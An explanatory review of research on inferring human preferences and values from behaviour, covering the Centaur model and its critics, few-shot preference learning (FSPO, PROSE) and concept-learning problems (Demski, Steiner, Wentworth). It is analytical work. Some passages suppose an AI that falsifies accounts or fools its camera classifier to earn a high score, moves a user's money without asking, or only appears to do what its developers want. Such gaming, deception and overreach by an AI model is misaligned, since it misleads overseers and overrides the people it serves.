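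Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, fine-tuned to predict the key presses. Training left the original model unchanged and adjusted only a set of added parameters, equal to 0.15% of the model's size. Only errors in predicting human responses counted, so the model was not trained to write instructions. Training took about five days on a single processor.

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they used the original Llama and 14 established models from psychology and statistics, each built for particular kinds of task. One was prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of choices between gambles, in which losses count for more than gains and people give small probabilities too much weight. The score is the average of −log P, where P is the probability that a model gave to what the participant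 actually did, so lower is better:

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Established model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

A score of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave the participant's actual choice a probability of about 64%, since e^(−0.44) ≈ 0.64. Llama typically gave it about 56%, and the established models about 57%. Centaur did better than the established models in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues compared them.

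The other three tests measured how far this ability extends to unfamiliar experiments. One replaced the story in a familiar task, in which participants flew spaceships to planets in search of treasure, with a story about riding magic carpets. Another used three slot machines, a number that no experiment in Psych-101 had used. The third tested logical reasoning, which the researchers had deliberately left out of Psych-101. Centaur also predicted people's choices in six further kinds of experiment, including moral decisions and economic games.

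The comparison favours Centaur in one respect, because each established model used one set of parameters for everybody, while Centaur could read each participant's earlier responses. Suppose a participant turns down her first 30 gambles. Centaur can use those refusals to predict that she will remain cautious, but a version of prospect theory fitted to the whole group still predicts the choices of an average person. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, note that researchers usually fit the established models to individuals, and that testing these models with shared parameters puts them at a disadvantage.

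### Whether Centaur responds to the task

A model can predict most of a person's choices without capturing her reasons for them. Suppose a participant chooses between two slot machines 100 times. The first pays out more often for 50 rounds, then the second does. She notices after a few rounds and switches once. A rule that predicts she will repeat her previous choice is right for 98 of her 99 later choices, but a simulation that uses the rule to make every choice after the first never switches.

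Namazova and colleagues fed Centaur's own choices back to it as it played. After the payouts reversed, it switched much less clearly than a standard learning model did, and in some runs it stayed with the first machine to the end. The original Llama predicted choices less accurately than Centaur but switched more convincingly. This test compared behavior with the learning model's, not with that of real participants. In a card-sorting test that wasn't in its training data, Centaur made far more errors than people do.

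Results were mixed on a third task, in which participants choose between two slot machines either once or six times. When people have more choices left, they more often try the machine that looks worse, because they can still use what they learn. Binz and colleagues had found that when Centaur played this game, it earned about as much as people (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that its play hardly depended on how many choices remained. The two teams measured different features of the game, so both could be right.

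Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took information away from Centaur in the four tasks it had predicted best. In one of these, people choose which trees to plant in which garden. The researchers tried three changes:

- They removed the instructions but kept the record of what each participant saw and did.
- They replaced the instructions with an order always to output the letter J.
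- They removed everything except the sequence of key presses.

Centaur still predicted choices better than the established models in all four tasks when instructions were missing or misleading, and in two of the tasks when it was given only key presses. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial patterns in the data.

The key presses alone are the better evidence for this, because a model that knows nothing about trees or gardens can only be using habits such as repeating or alternating keys. The order to output J is a weaker test because Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to predict participants, not to obey. Participants soon press other keys in the record, so a good predictor should disregard the order. Removing the instructions also leaves many clues, because the record still includes the trees and the points participants would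 have earned. Liu and Ding raise the same doubt about *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, an earlier study in which Centaur did much better than established models although the instructions lacked crucial information.

Centaur predicted choices significantly better with the original text than with any of the altered versions, so it did use some of the information about the task. Liu and Ding acknowledge this and say their results don't invalidate the general approach. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who took part in neither study, told Live Science that the broader programme was not refuted but that the burden of proof had shifted (*Can AI really simulate human thinking?*). Centaur's creators had not answered Live Science's questions when the article appeared.

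Other critics point out that Centaur lacks human limits. According to a news report in Science (2025), it could recall far more digits than a person and respond with superhuman reaction times. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that even a model that passed such tests might explain nothing, because successful prediction isn't explanation. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) questions whether the experiments remain the same when they are written out as text. One requires people to press a key quickly after some signals and hold back after others, and reading a transcript doesn't put anyone under that pressure. The paper proposes giving people the text that Centaur received and comparing their answers with the original data.

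Binz and colleagues acknowledge that Psych-101 excludes experiments they could not express in words, contains little about individual differences and draws heavily on people from rich Western countries. In *Computational Analysis of 100K Choice Dilemmas*, Bhatia, van Baal and colleagues (2025) cite evidence of a more general limit, that people's choices between gambles are only weakly related to the risks they take in everyday life.

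### What a correct prediction leaves open

If future versions of Centaur overcame all these problems and predicted people almost perfectly, they would give us a good approximation to the policy π. But they still wouldn't show which part of π is preference. Key-pressing habits, for example, are part of π, so capturing them improves predictions, but they reveal nothing about what a person wants.

Take an employee who can have $40 for sure or a 50% chance of $100. A model predicts that she will take the $40 seven times out of ten, and it is right. The gamble is worth $50 on average, so she seems to be giving something up. At least four explanations fit:

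| Explanation | How she values $40 | How she values the gamble | What would serve her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra money matters less the more she has (the value of $x is √x) | 6.3 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | The $40 |
| She falsely believes the chance is 35% | 40 | 0.35 × 100 = 35 | The gamble, once she knows the odds |
| She knows the chance is 50% but gives it a weight of only 35% | 40 | 0.35 × 100 = 35 | The gamble |
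| Losing would disappoint her as much as losing $30 | 40 | 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 30 = 35 | The $40 |

Under noisy rationality, each explanation predicts exactly 70% with a suitable β (about 0.64 for the first and 0.17 for the others).

More observations can rule out some of these explanations. If we offer her $30 instead of $40, the first explanation predicts she will usually still take the sure amount, because √30 is about 5.5. The other three predict she will usually gamble, because 35 is more than 30. If we let her test the coin until she is convinced it is fair, the false belief should disappear. Data on the scale of Psych-101 are very useful for comparisons like the first, in which we change the amount offered.

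But no further gamble of this kind can separate the distorted weight from the disappointment. Suppose she gives a probability p the weight w(p), so that a chance p of winning x dollars feels worth w(p) · x. We get the same value for every such gamble if we assume that she weighs probabilities correctly and that losing costs her

d = x · (p − w(p)) / (1 − p)

For the employee, d = 100 × 0.15 / 0.5 = 30. People tend to give too much weight to very small chances of winning, which makes d negative. Losing then brings some consolation, which we could interpret as the pleasure of having imagined a win. A perfect predictor would make the same forecasts under both accounts, as the theorem about planners and reward functions implies. But an AI choosing for the employee should gamble under one account and take the $40 under the other.

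We could ask her how she would feel if she lost, but trusting her answer requires a normative assumption. Even then, somebody has to decide whether avoiding disappointment is a preference to respect or a weakness to correct. Psych-101 can't settle this, because it records what people did without labelling any of it as a mistake.

Looking inside the model doesn't separate people's wants from their errors either. Binz and colleagues found that after training on human choices, Centaur's internal numbers better predicted brain scans of people performing a similar task. This may help researchers identify the processes the brain uses, but someone would still have to label those processes as wants or errors. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) disputes even the earlier inference from similar behaviour to similar mechanisms.

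However, Centaur can help researchers write down the planner. In one experiment, people chose between two products, each with positive or negative ratings from four experts of differing reliability. Binz and colleagues asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the choices. It suggested that people count the positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert only to break a tie. The researchers then examined the choices that Centaur predicted well but this rule didn't. In all of them, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. A readable rule that blends the two strategies predicted choices about as well as Centaur.

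Whether following this rule is a mistake depends on what the buyer wants. If she only wants the better product, and we know how often each expert is right, we can calculate how much she loses by following the rule. If she trusts the first expert because he cares about safety as much as she does, following him may be what she wants.

Liu and colleagues propose training one model to match how people behave and another to match how people expect others to behave. Comparing the two could help find biases. If the behaviour model predicts that people will buy a lottery ticket and the expectation model predicts that they won't, the buyers may be making an error that observers overlook, or they may have a preference that observers don't share. Because either is possible, the disagreement would only show where labels are most needed.

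Bhatia and colleagues get closer to what people want by starting with the reasons for a choice. They collected more than 100,000 dilemmas, mostly from a Reddit advice forum, and had GPT-3.5 list the benefits and drawbacks of each option. Human judges considered about 90% of these reasons accurate. A program then scored the reasons on 207 considerations from the psychological literature, such as money, safety and loyalty. Combined with established theories of choice, the scores predicted people's choices better than the raw text or the participants' demographics or personalities did.

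An AI that knows someone is weighing a higher salary against living near her parents has a better starting point than one that knows only that she turned down the job. But listing both considerations doesn't determine how much each should count. Also, the participants in the prediction test judged dilemmas that the researchers gave them, so their choices are evidence of which reasons persuade people. Nobody measured whether the options they picked would have made the original writers better off.

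## Learning moral judgements and personal preferences from a few examples

Centaur learned from more than ten million choices by tens of thousands of people. An AI that serves one person will have far fewer of her judgements, perhaps ten or twenty. How much it can learn from them depends on which cases it treats as alike. If she says that stealing a coin from a shopkeeper is wrong, the AI should become more cautious about refusing to pay a taxi driver, but not about buying a coffee.

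In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) studied how much a humanlike sense of similarity helps a system learn human values. They use the term "representational alignment" for how closely two systems agree about which items are similar. To measure it, they collect each system's similarity ratings for every pair of items and calculate the correlation between the two sets of ratings.

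### How one rating informs others

A kernel is a function that scores how similar two items are. Suppose that 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, and that refusing to pay the taxi driver has a similarity of 0.8 to the theft, while buying a coffee has a similarity of only 0.1. Someone rates the theft −2 on a moral scale from −3 to 3. In Gaussian process regression, a standard method, the AI starts with a guess of 0 for every action and moves each guess towards the rating in proportion to the action's similarity to the theft. It now predicts 0.8 × −2 = −1.6 for refusing to pay, a clear warning, and 0.1 × −2 = −0.2 for buying a coffee, about which it has learned almost nothing.

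With several ratings, the prediction for a new action is

ŷ = k\*ᵀ K⁻¹ y

y lists the ratings, K contains the similarities among the rated actions, and k\* contains the similarities between the new action and the rated ones. K⁻¹ prevents double-counting when two rated actions are nearly alike. If the coffee now gets a rating of 1 and its similarity to refusing the taxi fare is 0.2, the prediction for the taxi becomes −1.45.

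A poor kernel can reverse this conclusion. One of the kernels that Wynn and colleagues tried compares only the lengths of the sentences that describe the actions. In their list, the theft takes 38 characters, the coffee 47 and the taxi 55, so by length the taxi is closer to the coffee. If we swap the two similarities to represent this, the same ratings give a different answer:

| Kernel | Taxi and theft | Taxi and coffee | Predicted rating for the taxi |
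|---|---|---|---|
| By meaning | 0.8 | 0.2 | −1.45 |
| By length | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.55 |

The AI would then consider refusing to pay mildly good, and might have to do it to find out otherwise.

Under simplifying assumptions, Wynn and colleagues show that the error in such predictions grows as the AI's kernel becomes less like the human one. Mistakes about how similar new actions are to rated ones increase this error more than mistakes about how similar the rated actions are to one another.

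### Fifty actions with simulated scores

The first test was a simulation with 50 actions, each with a moral score between −3 and 3. In each round, the AI could choose among ten of them. It drew a plausible score for each one based on what it had learned so far, took the action with the highest draw, and then received that action's true score plus random noise. Drawing scores this way, called Thompson sampling, makes the AI sometimes try actions whose scores it is uncertain about.

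The researchers started with a kernel calculated from the true scores. They then made it worse by replacing the scores of up to 50 actions with random numbers before calculating the similarities. In more than 2,300 experiments, representational alignment had these correlations with the results:

| Learning method | Mean reward | Immoral actions taken | Different actions tried before learning the scores |
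|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector regression | 0.750 | −0.798 | −0.765 |
| Kernel regression | 0.711 | −0.749 | −0.753 |
| Gaussian process regression | 0.647 | −0.696 | −0.663 |

All three methods predict scores from similarities, so the pattern doesn't depend on the details of one algorithm. For comparison, the researchers ran an AI that learned about each action separately, without similarities. Below a certain level of alignment, the AIs with a kernel did worse than this AI, because a wrong kernel applies each rating to the wrong actions.

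But the undamaged kernel already contained most of the answer. If similarity depends only on how far apart two moral scores are, the kernel and accurate ratings of two actions with different scores determine the other 48 scores. Reversing the sign of every score would leave the kernel unchanged, so the kernel alone can't show which end of the scale is good. This is the same problem as telling R from −R, and here a couple of labels solve it. The simulation illustrates Armstrong's optimistic scenario, in which the AI already has the right distinctions and people only need to name them.

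### Similarities from people and language models

To test whether real representations contain such distinctions, Wynn and colleagues took 50 actions from ETHICS, a collection of moral scenarios. The actions include demanding an Oscar because you have won a Golden Globe, and taking a break to stretch while working from home. Two hundred people judged how similar pairs of actions were, and another 20 rated how ethical each action was from 0 to 100. A further 180 rated the actions on nine other scales, such as honesty, loyalty and enjoyability.

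The researchers then obtained kernels from 20 language models. Sixteen of the models turn a sentence into a list of numbers, so the researchers could calculate how close two sentences were. They asked the other four, all versions of GPT, how related two actions were. GPT-4 agreed most with people, with a correlation of only 0.40. The lowest correlation was 0.06.

With each kernel, an AI practised on 25 of the actions for 1,000 rounds, then chose among the other 25 without further learning. Alignment correlated at 0.63 with the mean moral score of the AI's choices among the new actions, and at −0.69 with the number of immoral actions it chose (those rated below 50). When the researchers counted only similarities between practised and new actions, the correlations strengthened to 0.77 and −0.77, as the theory predicted.

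The results during practice were weaker. Alignment had a correlation of 0.36 with the mean score, and AIs with more humanlike kernels took slightly more immoral actions. Wynn and colleagues explain that most of these were rated just under 50, and that such AIs took far fewer of the worst actions. The practice was also long, with an average of 40 ratings per action, which is more than most people would give an assistant. The experiment therefore shows that AIs can generalize from ratings of 25 actions to 25 others, but not that a handful of ratings is enough.

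The kernel based on sentence length served as a control. The researchers used it and the human kernel to learn either morality or the length of the sentences, which they also put on a scale up to 100:

| Kernel | Goal | Mean score, practised actions | Mean score, new actions | Bad choices, practised actions | Bad choices, new actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Morality | 80.0 | 71.3 | 38 | 18 |
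| Length | Morality | 44.1 | 51.6 | 594 | 438 |
| Human | Length | 70.2 | 48.3 | 72 | 476 |
| Length | Length | 80.4 | 44.3 | 31 | 531 |

The human kernel was far better for learning morality. The length kernel was better for learning length during practice, but it didn't help with new actions, even on its own task. Its results varied a great deal depending on which 25 actions the AI had practised on.

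Language models with more human-like kernels may also be better in other ways, which could explain the correlations. To test this, Wynn and colleagues gradually moved each model's similarities towards the human ones and changed nothing else. Every model's performance improved, which is stronger evidence than the correlations that the similarities themselves matter.

They also let nine language models choose actions directly, with earlier ratings listed in the prompt. On average, most took fewer than one immoral action per run, and the worst took about three. The models' developers had already trained them on human moral judgements, so the ratings could add little. Current assistants are even more capable, so judging whether theft is wrong is too easy to be a useful test for them.

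None of this distinguishes a moral value from a bias. The researchers averaged 20 ratings per action, which reduces random errors but keeps any bias the raters share. Suppose everyone judges a theft too leniently because the sum is small, and rates it −1 instead of −2. A good kernel extends this error to similar actions as effectively as it extends values. In the taxi example, the prediction rises from −1.45 to −0.67, although nobody has rated the taxi.

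The same method could learn to recognise biases if people labelled cases as bias or preference instead of rating how ethical they are. This would work only if people's sense of similarity groups biases together. On one of the ten scales, which measured how difficult people found each action, a more humanlike kernel didn't help the AI with new actions. The researchers suspect that difficulty depends too much on the individual. Biases may pose the same problem, because whether something is a lapse may also depend on the individual, as it does with spending on payday.

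### Working out which kind of user someone is

Averaging ratings also hides real disagreements. If half of a system's users want the most helpful answer and the other half want the most honest one, a single reward function will suit neither group well. Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues (2024), in *Few-shot Steerable Alignment*, address this by training a reward model that adapts to each user. It belongs to a family called neural processes and learns in four steps:

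1. From the records of many users, the training program picks one user and divides her choices into examples and test questions.
2. A neural network turns each example into a list of numbers and combines the lists into a summary of the user.
3. Another network uses this summary to score possible answers.
4. The program adjusts both networks so that the scores predict her choices on the test questions, then moves on to another user.

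A new user needs to provide only a few choices, from which the trained networks compute a summary without any further training.

In a simple test, the options were numbers between 0 and 1. All the simulated users preferred higher numbers up to 0.5. Beyond that, half of them wanted still higher numbers and half wanted lower ones. The two groups disagree about half of all pairs, so without knowing someone's group, it is impossible to predict more than 75% of the choices. A choice between two options on which the groups disagree reveals the group at once, while any other choice reveals nothing. After n choices, an ideal learner that knew about the two groups would therefore be right in 1 − ¼ · (½)ⁿ of cases. The table compares this with the percentages that Kobalczyk and colleagues report:

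| Examples from the user | Neural process | Ideal learner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.2 | 75.0 |
| 1 | 80.0 | 87.5 |
| 3 | 88.2 | 96.9 |
| 5 | 93.6 | 99.2 |
| 10 | 97.2 | 100.0 |

The neural process had to discover the groups from data and still came close to the limit with ten examples.

Kobalczyk and colleagues then used real questions and answers from UltraFeedback, a data set that scores answers for helpfulness and honesty. The users were again simulated, and each always chose either the more helpful or the more honest answer. When the researchers kept only pairs on which these users disagreed, an ordinary reward model predicted 50% of choices correctly, no better than chance. With ten examples, the neural process nearly matched models trained separately for each type of user. The method also worked for fine-tuning Gemma 2B, a small language model, but the team didn't test it with real people.

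In reality, helpful answers are often honest too, so many choices reveal little about which quality someone cares about. If the two scores follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, the best possible guess after one choice is wrong with probability

¼ + arcsin(ρ) / 2π

At ρ = −1, the more helpful answer is always the less honest one, so one choice is enough to tell which quality the user prefers. A guess based on one choice is wrong 25% of the time at ρ = 0 and 37% of the time at ρ = 0.7, and is no better than chance at ρ = 1. Kobalczyk and colleagues also found that a model trained mostly on uninformative pairs was later worse at telling users apart, even when given informative examples. They suggest that future systems should select the most informative pairs.

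This result also explains why the method can't separate a preference from a bias. One user might choose long answers because she enjoys detail, and another because she mistakes length for accuracy. If they always make the same choices, the system will compute the same summary for both, however many examples they give.

A researcher could create an informative pair by telling both users that the short answer is just as accurate. But someone would have to include such pairs in the training data and supply the normative assumptions needed to interpret the responses.

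### Training on invented users

Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026) went further by testing a similar idea on real people in *FSPO* (few-shot preference optimization), which treats each user as a small learning problem. The prompt contains a few questions with two answers each, the user's preferred answer to each question, and a new question. Training makes the answer this user would prefer more likely and the other less likely. After training on many users, the language model can adapt to a new one from the prompt alone. For example, if a user would rather take her children to a museum than go on a bar crawl, the model should suggest a family-friendly holiday in Mexico instead of Cancún's nightlife.

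N choices between two answers can distinguish at most 2ᴺ kinds of user, which is 16 for four choices and 256 for eight. People differ in many more ways, so the model has to rely on what it learned from the users in its training data about which preferences tend to go together. Collecting enough data from real people would be expensive, so Singh and colleagues used language models to generate fictional users and more than a million of their preferences.

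For general questions, the researchers created 1,500 users from combinations of age, gender and region. The first descriptions were often too vague. A user whose description didn't mention food might prefer a vegan cake in one question and a steakhouse in the next. The researchers had GPT-4o go through pairs of answers. When a description didn't determine the user's choice, the model picked an answer at random and added a detail that would justify it. This reduced the entropy of the preferences from 0.92 bits, nearly that of a coin toss (1 bit), to 0.19 bits.

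The model needs consistent users to learn from, but real people are not consistent. A man may want to eat less meat and still pick the steakhouse every Friday. In the invented population, his choice would need an extra detail such as "loves steak", which turns the lapse into a preference. A model trained on such users learns to treat every choice as an expression of who the person is, so the training data in effect supply the normative assumption that people choose what they want.

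The researchers removed one kind of error by showing the language model that acted as judge each pair of answers in both orders, and discarding the pair if the verdict changed. They reasonably assumed that nobody's preference depends on which answer comes first. This filtering corrects a bias of the AI judge, but doesn't teach the trained model that users can have biases too.

Singh and colleagues measured how often a judge preferred the answers of each method to those of Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model that knew nothing about the user. In one set of tests, the models wrote reviews of films, books and series for users who liked positive or negative, short or long reviews. These are the win rates in per cent, with eight examples per user for the reviews:

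| Method | Reviews, types of user from training | Reviews, intermediate users | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt only | 69.1 | 59.1 | 63.2 |
| IPO | – | – | 72.4 |
| FSPO | 80.4 | 73.6 | 82.6 |
| FSPO with a written description of the user | 92.3 | 84.6 | 90.3 |
| The user's true description in the prompt | – | – | 90.9 |

With four examples instead of eight, FSPO still won 78.4% and 71.3% of the comparisons on reviews. When it had to adapt explanations to a user's level of education, it won 97.8% on an easy version of the task and 91.8% on a hard one. The best version of FSPO first writes a description of the user based on her examples, then uses it to answer the question. It did almost as well as a model given the true description.

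The IPO row presumably shows ordinary preference training with the same objective but no information about individual users. If so, a good part of FSPO's advantage over Llama comes from giving better answers in general rather than from tailoring them to the user.

The researchers then recruited 50 people online, had them label some pairs of answers, and showed them answers to 11 other questions. The participants preferred FSPO's answer to the original model's 68% of the time. They preferred it 72% of the time to the answer from a version fine-tuned on the same kind of answers without preferences. These rates are clearly better than chance, but lower than those with invented users. It is also unclear how much the participants' own labels contributed, because the researchers didn't compare FSPO with the IPO model in this study.

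The participants judged which answer they liked better when they read it, but people can like answers that are bad for them. Suppose a woman who is trying to drink less labels her examples on a Friday evening and picks the bar crawl each time. FSPO would describe her as someone who loves nightlife and recommend more of it, and she might prefer that answer too. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that personalisation could reinforce users' biases or create echo chambers. They limited the study to questions such as travel plans, where they expected little harm, and left safeguards to future work.

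### Preferences from writing samples

Labelling pairs of answers takes effort, whereas most people have already written hundreds of emails. Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, present PROSE, a method that infers how someone likes to write from texts she has written. No weights change. The same language model does all the work, in these steps:

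1. It writes its own version of an email or summary that the user has also written, following its current description of her preferences.
2. It compares the two texts and revises the description to reduce the difference.
3. It repeats this until its version matches hers, the description stops changing or it reaches a maximum number of attempts.
4. It splits the descriptions into components, such as "use emojis" and "use alliterations".
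5. It scores how well each component fits up to three earlier samples, from −2 for a clear contradiction to 2 for clear support, and drops components with a low average.

For instance, the model might infer from an email about a football match that the user likes emojis and sporting metaphors. On her earlier emails, the emojis might score 2, 1 and 2, an average of 1.67, and the metaphors 1, −1 and −2, an average of −0.67. With a threshold of 0, PROSE would keep the emojis and drop the metaphors.

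An earlier method, CIPHER, also produces a written description, but it learns from the changes people make to an AI's draft and doesn't revise its inferences in this way. The draft influences what the user writes, an effect similar to anchoring, so the edited text mixes her preferences with the AI's habits. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues therefore built a new test, PLUME, in which the user and the AI write separately. This improves the data by removing one source of distortion, but it doesn't teach the AI to recognise that distortion.

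They tested PROSE with four language models, and its texts matched the users' preferences 33% better than CIPHER's. The usual alternative is to put the writing samples in the prompt as examples. Combining the two methods raised the improvement over CIPHER to 47%, and was up to 9% better than using the samples alone. Based on these figures, the samples alone seem to have done about as well as PROSE alone, so the main advantage of PROSE may be that the user can read what the AI has inferred.

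The "users" in these tests were GPT-4o instructed to write in a particular style, such as that of an old radio broadcast. The researchers chose styles unlike language models' usual writing and avoided overlapping preferences, which makes the inferences easier to score. These simulated users have no unwanted writing habits, so the tests can show whether PROSE recovers the instructions, but not what it would do with someone who doesn't write the way they want to.

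Checking against further samples removes components that fit only one text. This filters out one-off errors but not systematic ones, which appear in every sample. For example, a consultant might always underestimate how long her work will take and promise in each email to finish by Friday. PROSE would find strong support for "offer early deadlines", and an assistant following this description would make the same promises on her behalf. Inference based on noisy rationality has the same weakness.

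PROSE and the best version of FSPO put their conclusions into words, so people could add the missing labels to those conclusions. The consultant could read ten components and mark "offer early deadlines" as a mistake, which would take less effort than labelling hundreds of emails. The woman who is trying to drink less could correct the claim that she loves nightlife. Each correction would apply to many future decisions. But the consultant would have to know that her estimates are too optimistic, and if she knew that, she might already be promising later dates. A colleague who has waited for her reports could probably label that component more accurately.

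## Which concept a few examples teach

Correct examples can still teach an AI the wrong concept. Suppose someone shows an AI ten months in which the employee managed her money well. In each month she saved, stayed out of debt and made every transfer herself. The AI could conclude that a good month is one when she saves, one when she makes her own decisions, or one that a person checking her accounts would praise. All three concepts fit the examples. But an AI that aimed only for saving might move her money without asking, and one that aimed for praise might falsify the accounts.

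### A world model, a classifier and a planner

*Stable Pointers to Value II*, by the AI researcher Abram Demski, illustrates this problem with an AI that learns from examples to build bridges. If its programmers train a classifier on camera images, the AI can get a high score by playing a video of bridge-building in front of its camera. The programmers can label such tricks as failures, but they can't think of all of them in advance, and the AI may keep learning new ones while the classifier stays the same.

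Demski describes a design that should avoid this, which he calls model-utility learning. It has three parts:

1. A world model, which the AI learns from unlabelled data by trying to predict what will happen.
2. A classifier, which people train on labelled examples. It judges the state of the world according to the model, not the camera image.
3. A planner, which looks for actions that lead to states the classifier rates highly.

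Playing a video no longer helps, because the world model then contains a screen and no bridge. The design also lets the programmers retrain the classifier if the AI adopts a better theory of physics, using the same examples described in the new terms. The earlier blog post *Communicating concepts in value learning* also recommends storing the examples and reapplying them whenever the AI learns more about the world.

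As in Armstrong's proposal, unlabelled data provide most of the knowledge and a few labels indicate what matters. Demski thinks the design has a serious flaw. People labelled the examples, so the concept "situations that people labelled as bridges for this system" fits them at least as well as the concept "bridges". More counterexamples can't rule out the first concept, because to do so people would have to label the same situation as both a bridge and not a bridge.

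If the labellers make mistakes, the unintended concept fits better than the intended one. We can compare the two by description length, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof. Suppose the labellers are wrong in 2% of cases. An AI that uses the intended concept has to record their mistakes separately, which takes about 0.14 bits per label on average. An AI that uses the concept "what the labellers call good" can predict the mistakes, but it needs a longer concept that includes how the labellers go wrong. Suppose this adds 50 bits:

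| Labels | Bits to record the mistakes | Extra bits for the labellers' concept | Shorter explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 50 | What is good |
| 100 | 14 | 50 | What is good |
| 1,000 | 141 | 50 | What the labellers call good |

Using only a few labels therefore has an unexpected advantage, because they contain too few mistakes to justify the 50 extra bits that the labellers' concept needs. But the figure of 50 is an assumption, and an AI that already has a detailed model of people would need fewer. If it needed only 10, it would already learn the labellers' concept from 100 labels.

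### Horses and potassium-40

Charlie Steiner discussed Demski's design in a 2018 post, *Can few-shot learning teach AI right from wrong?* He objected that the concept people have in mind is "a very small target to hit", and that many other concepts match the examples about as well. He quotes the post in *How to get value learning and reference wrong* (2019), along with unpublished drafts in which he had tried to solve the problem.

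According to one of the drafts, how many examples or words it takes to convey a concept depends on what the listener already knows. You could use gestures and broken Latin to get an ancient Roman to pick out horses. Horses are complicated, but he already has the concept, so a word worth about a dozen bits is enough to identify it (twelve bits can single out one of 4,096 concepts). Potassium-40, a radioactive form of potassium, is physically much simpler, but you would have to teach him a great deal before he could recognise it. Steiner wanted an AI for which concepts have short descriptions if they are obvious to people and long ones if they are alien to them.

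Most people can learn the difference between a wish and a lapse from a few examples, as they can with the concept of a horse but not with potassium-40. The same may be true of a language model trained on thousands of novels. But Steiner pointed out that this would not be enough, because the concept that best predicts people's examples is "the things the humans would give as examples". If people are trying to teach an AI what strawberries are, a plastic strawberry that fools them fits this concept. Steiner expected the difference between this concept and the intended one to matter only once the AI was very capable and working outside its training conditions, so earlier tests might not reveal it.

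He then tried to treat the examples as moves in a game, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. An AI could assume that whoever shows it real strawberries knows what it should learn and is trying to draw its attention to strawberries, and that the absence of plastic ones is informative. But the AI would have to identify the other player as the people rather than the whole process that produces the examples, mistakes included. Specifying the people is itself a case of teaching an AI which thing you mean, which is the problem the game was supposed to solve.

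Steiner concluded that the AI has to begin by understanding people. When he tried to work out how, he found that detailed models of people contained no single object he could call their values. He compares goodness to a heap. Whether someone calls a pile of sand a heap depends on the context, and nobody thinks there is an exact definition to discover. If what people call good also depends on context, there may be no unique concept for the examples to convey.

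Demski suggests letting people judge the AI's hypotheses as well as its actions. The AI could ask them to classify invented cases, such as a bridge in an imaginary world where nobody labels anything. If someone answers that it is still a bridge, the AI can rule out the concept that refers to labels. This requires the AI to explain its hypotheses in terms people understand, which Demski considers a large problem in its own right.

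### What the examples never vary

Even if the labellers make no mistakes, their examples may leave out something important. Arbital's *Natural language understanding of "right" will yield normativity* describes a case in which 18 things matter but only 17 differ between the good and bad examples. Nothing in the data then indicates that the 18th matters. In the employee's ten good months, she always made her own transfers, so an AI can't learn from these examples that it needs her consent. A reader of Demski's post gave a simpler case, in which an AI that learned the piano in a green room concludes that playing the piano requires a green room.

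More examples of the same kind don't solve this problem. A commenter on *Communicating concepts in value learning* imagined an AI with superhuman engineering skills that has seen millions of good burritos, bad burritos and other objects. It could make a burrito containing a tiny self-replicating machine or a new poison. This burrito would resemble the good ones in every respect that the examples cover. The post's author replied that an AI might avoid the mistake if it learned its own features of the world from unlabelled data, but doubted that scans of burritos would be enough. The AI would also need to observe what happens to people who eat them.

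A critic of the Arbital page thought it made the problem look too hard. If values contain a lot of information, an AI may just need proportionally more data. It could also work from an incomplete set of views about what is right, instead of turning "right" into a score and maximising it. Some of these views would be tentative and others firm, such as the view that it must respect people's autonomy. An AI that held this view would ask the employee before moving her money, even though it hadn't learned to do so from any of the ten months. But someone would have to make sure it held the view, through other labels or its reading.

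### Whether an AI already has the concept

John Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) makes a more hopeful argument, starting with the example of trees. A simulation of every molecule in a forest contains all the information about the trees, but nothing in it corresponds to the concept of a tree. Yet many kinds of neural network trained on images represent trees simply, for instance in the activity of a single neuron, even though nobody designed them to.

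Wentworth explains it by proposing that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary of the information about an object that is relevant to things far away from it. The exact position of each cell in a tree has almost no predictable effect on distant things, because random disturbances drown it out. The tree's species and size do have predictable effects. A system with limited memory that has to predict many things will therefore keep the summary and discard the rest, whatever its design.

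If human values are also a natural abstraction, a system trained to predict the world will acquire the concept without labels, and a few labels will be enough to select it. A reader compared this to a foreigner who points at two power outlets in turn. You would assume he means power outlets, although he could mean places where you shouldn't put a screwdriver. Another reader restated the argument as the claim that knowledge of the world can reduce the number of labels needed, but not to zero.

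Wentworth thought there was about a 70% chance that systems trained for prediction end up with a simple representation of human values. If they do, he gave a 10–20% chance that further training on labels would make an AI pursue those values. He put the overall chance at about 10% in the short term and about 5% in the long term.

The second probability is low because labels are only a proxy for values. Wentworth hopes that the AI will use its concept of human values to predict the labels, since this is easier than learning from scratch how people produced them. The labels would have to be good enough to lead the AI to that concept, but too noisy for it to discover exactly how people produced them. This is the range in the table above where the intended concept still gives the shorter explanation. Wentworth warns that this range may not exist. Developers would also probably keep whichever systems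 seem to work, so they might select one that is good at appearing to do what they want.

He later complained that almost everyone had misread him. He was fairly confident only that the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions. He was much less sure about values themselves, which differ more between cultures than the concept of a tree does. In *The Pointers Problem*, he argues that the conceptual difficulty is pointing an AI at the right things in its world model. The AI has to keep track of what a person's concepts referred to as its description of the world improves.

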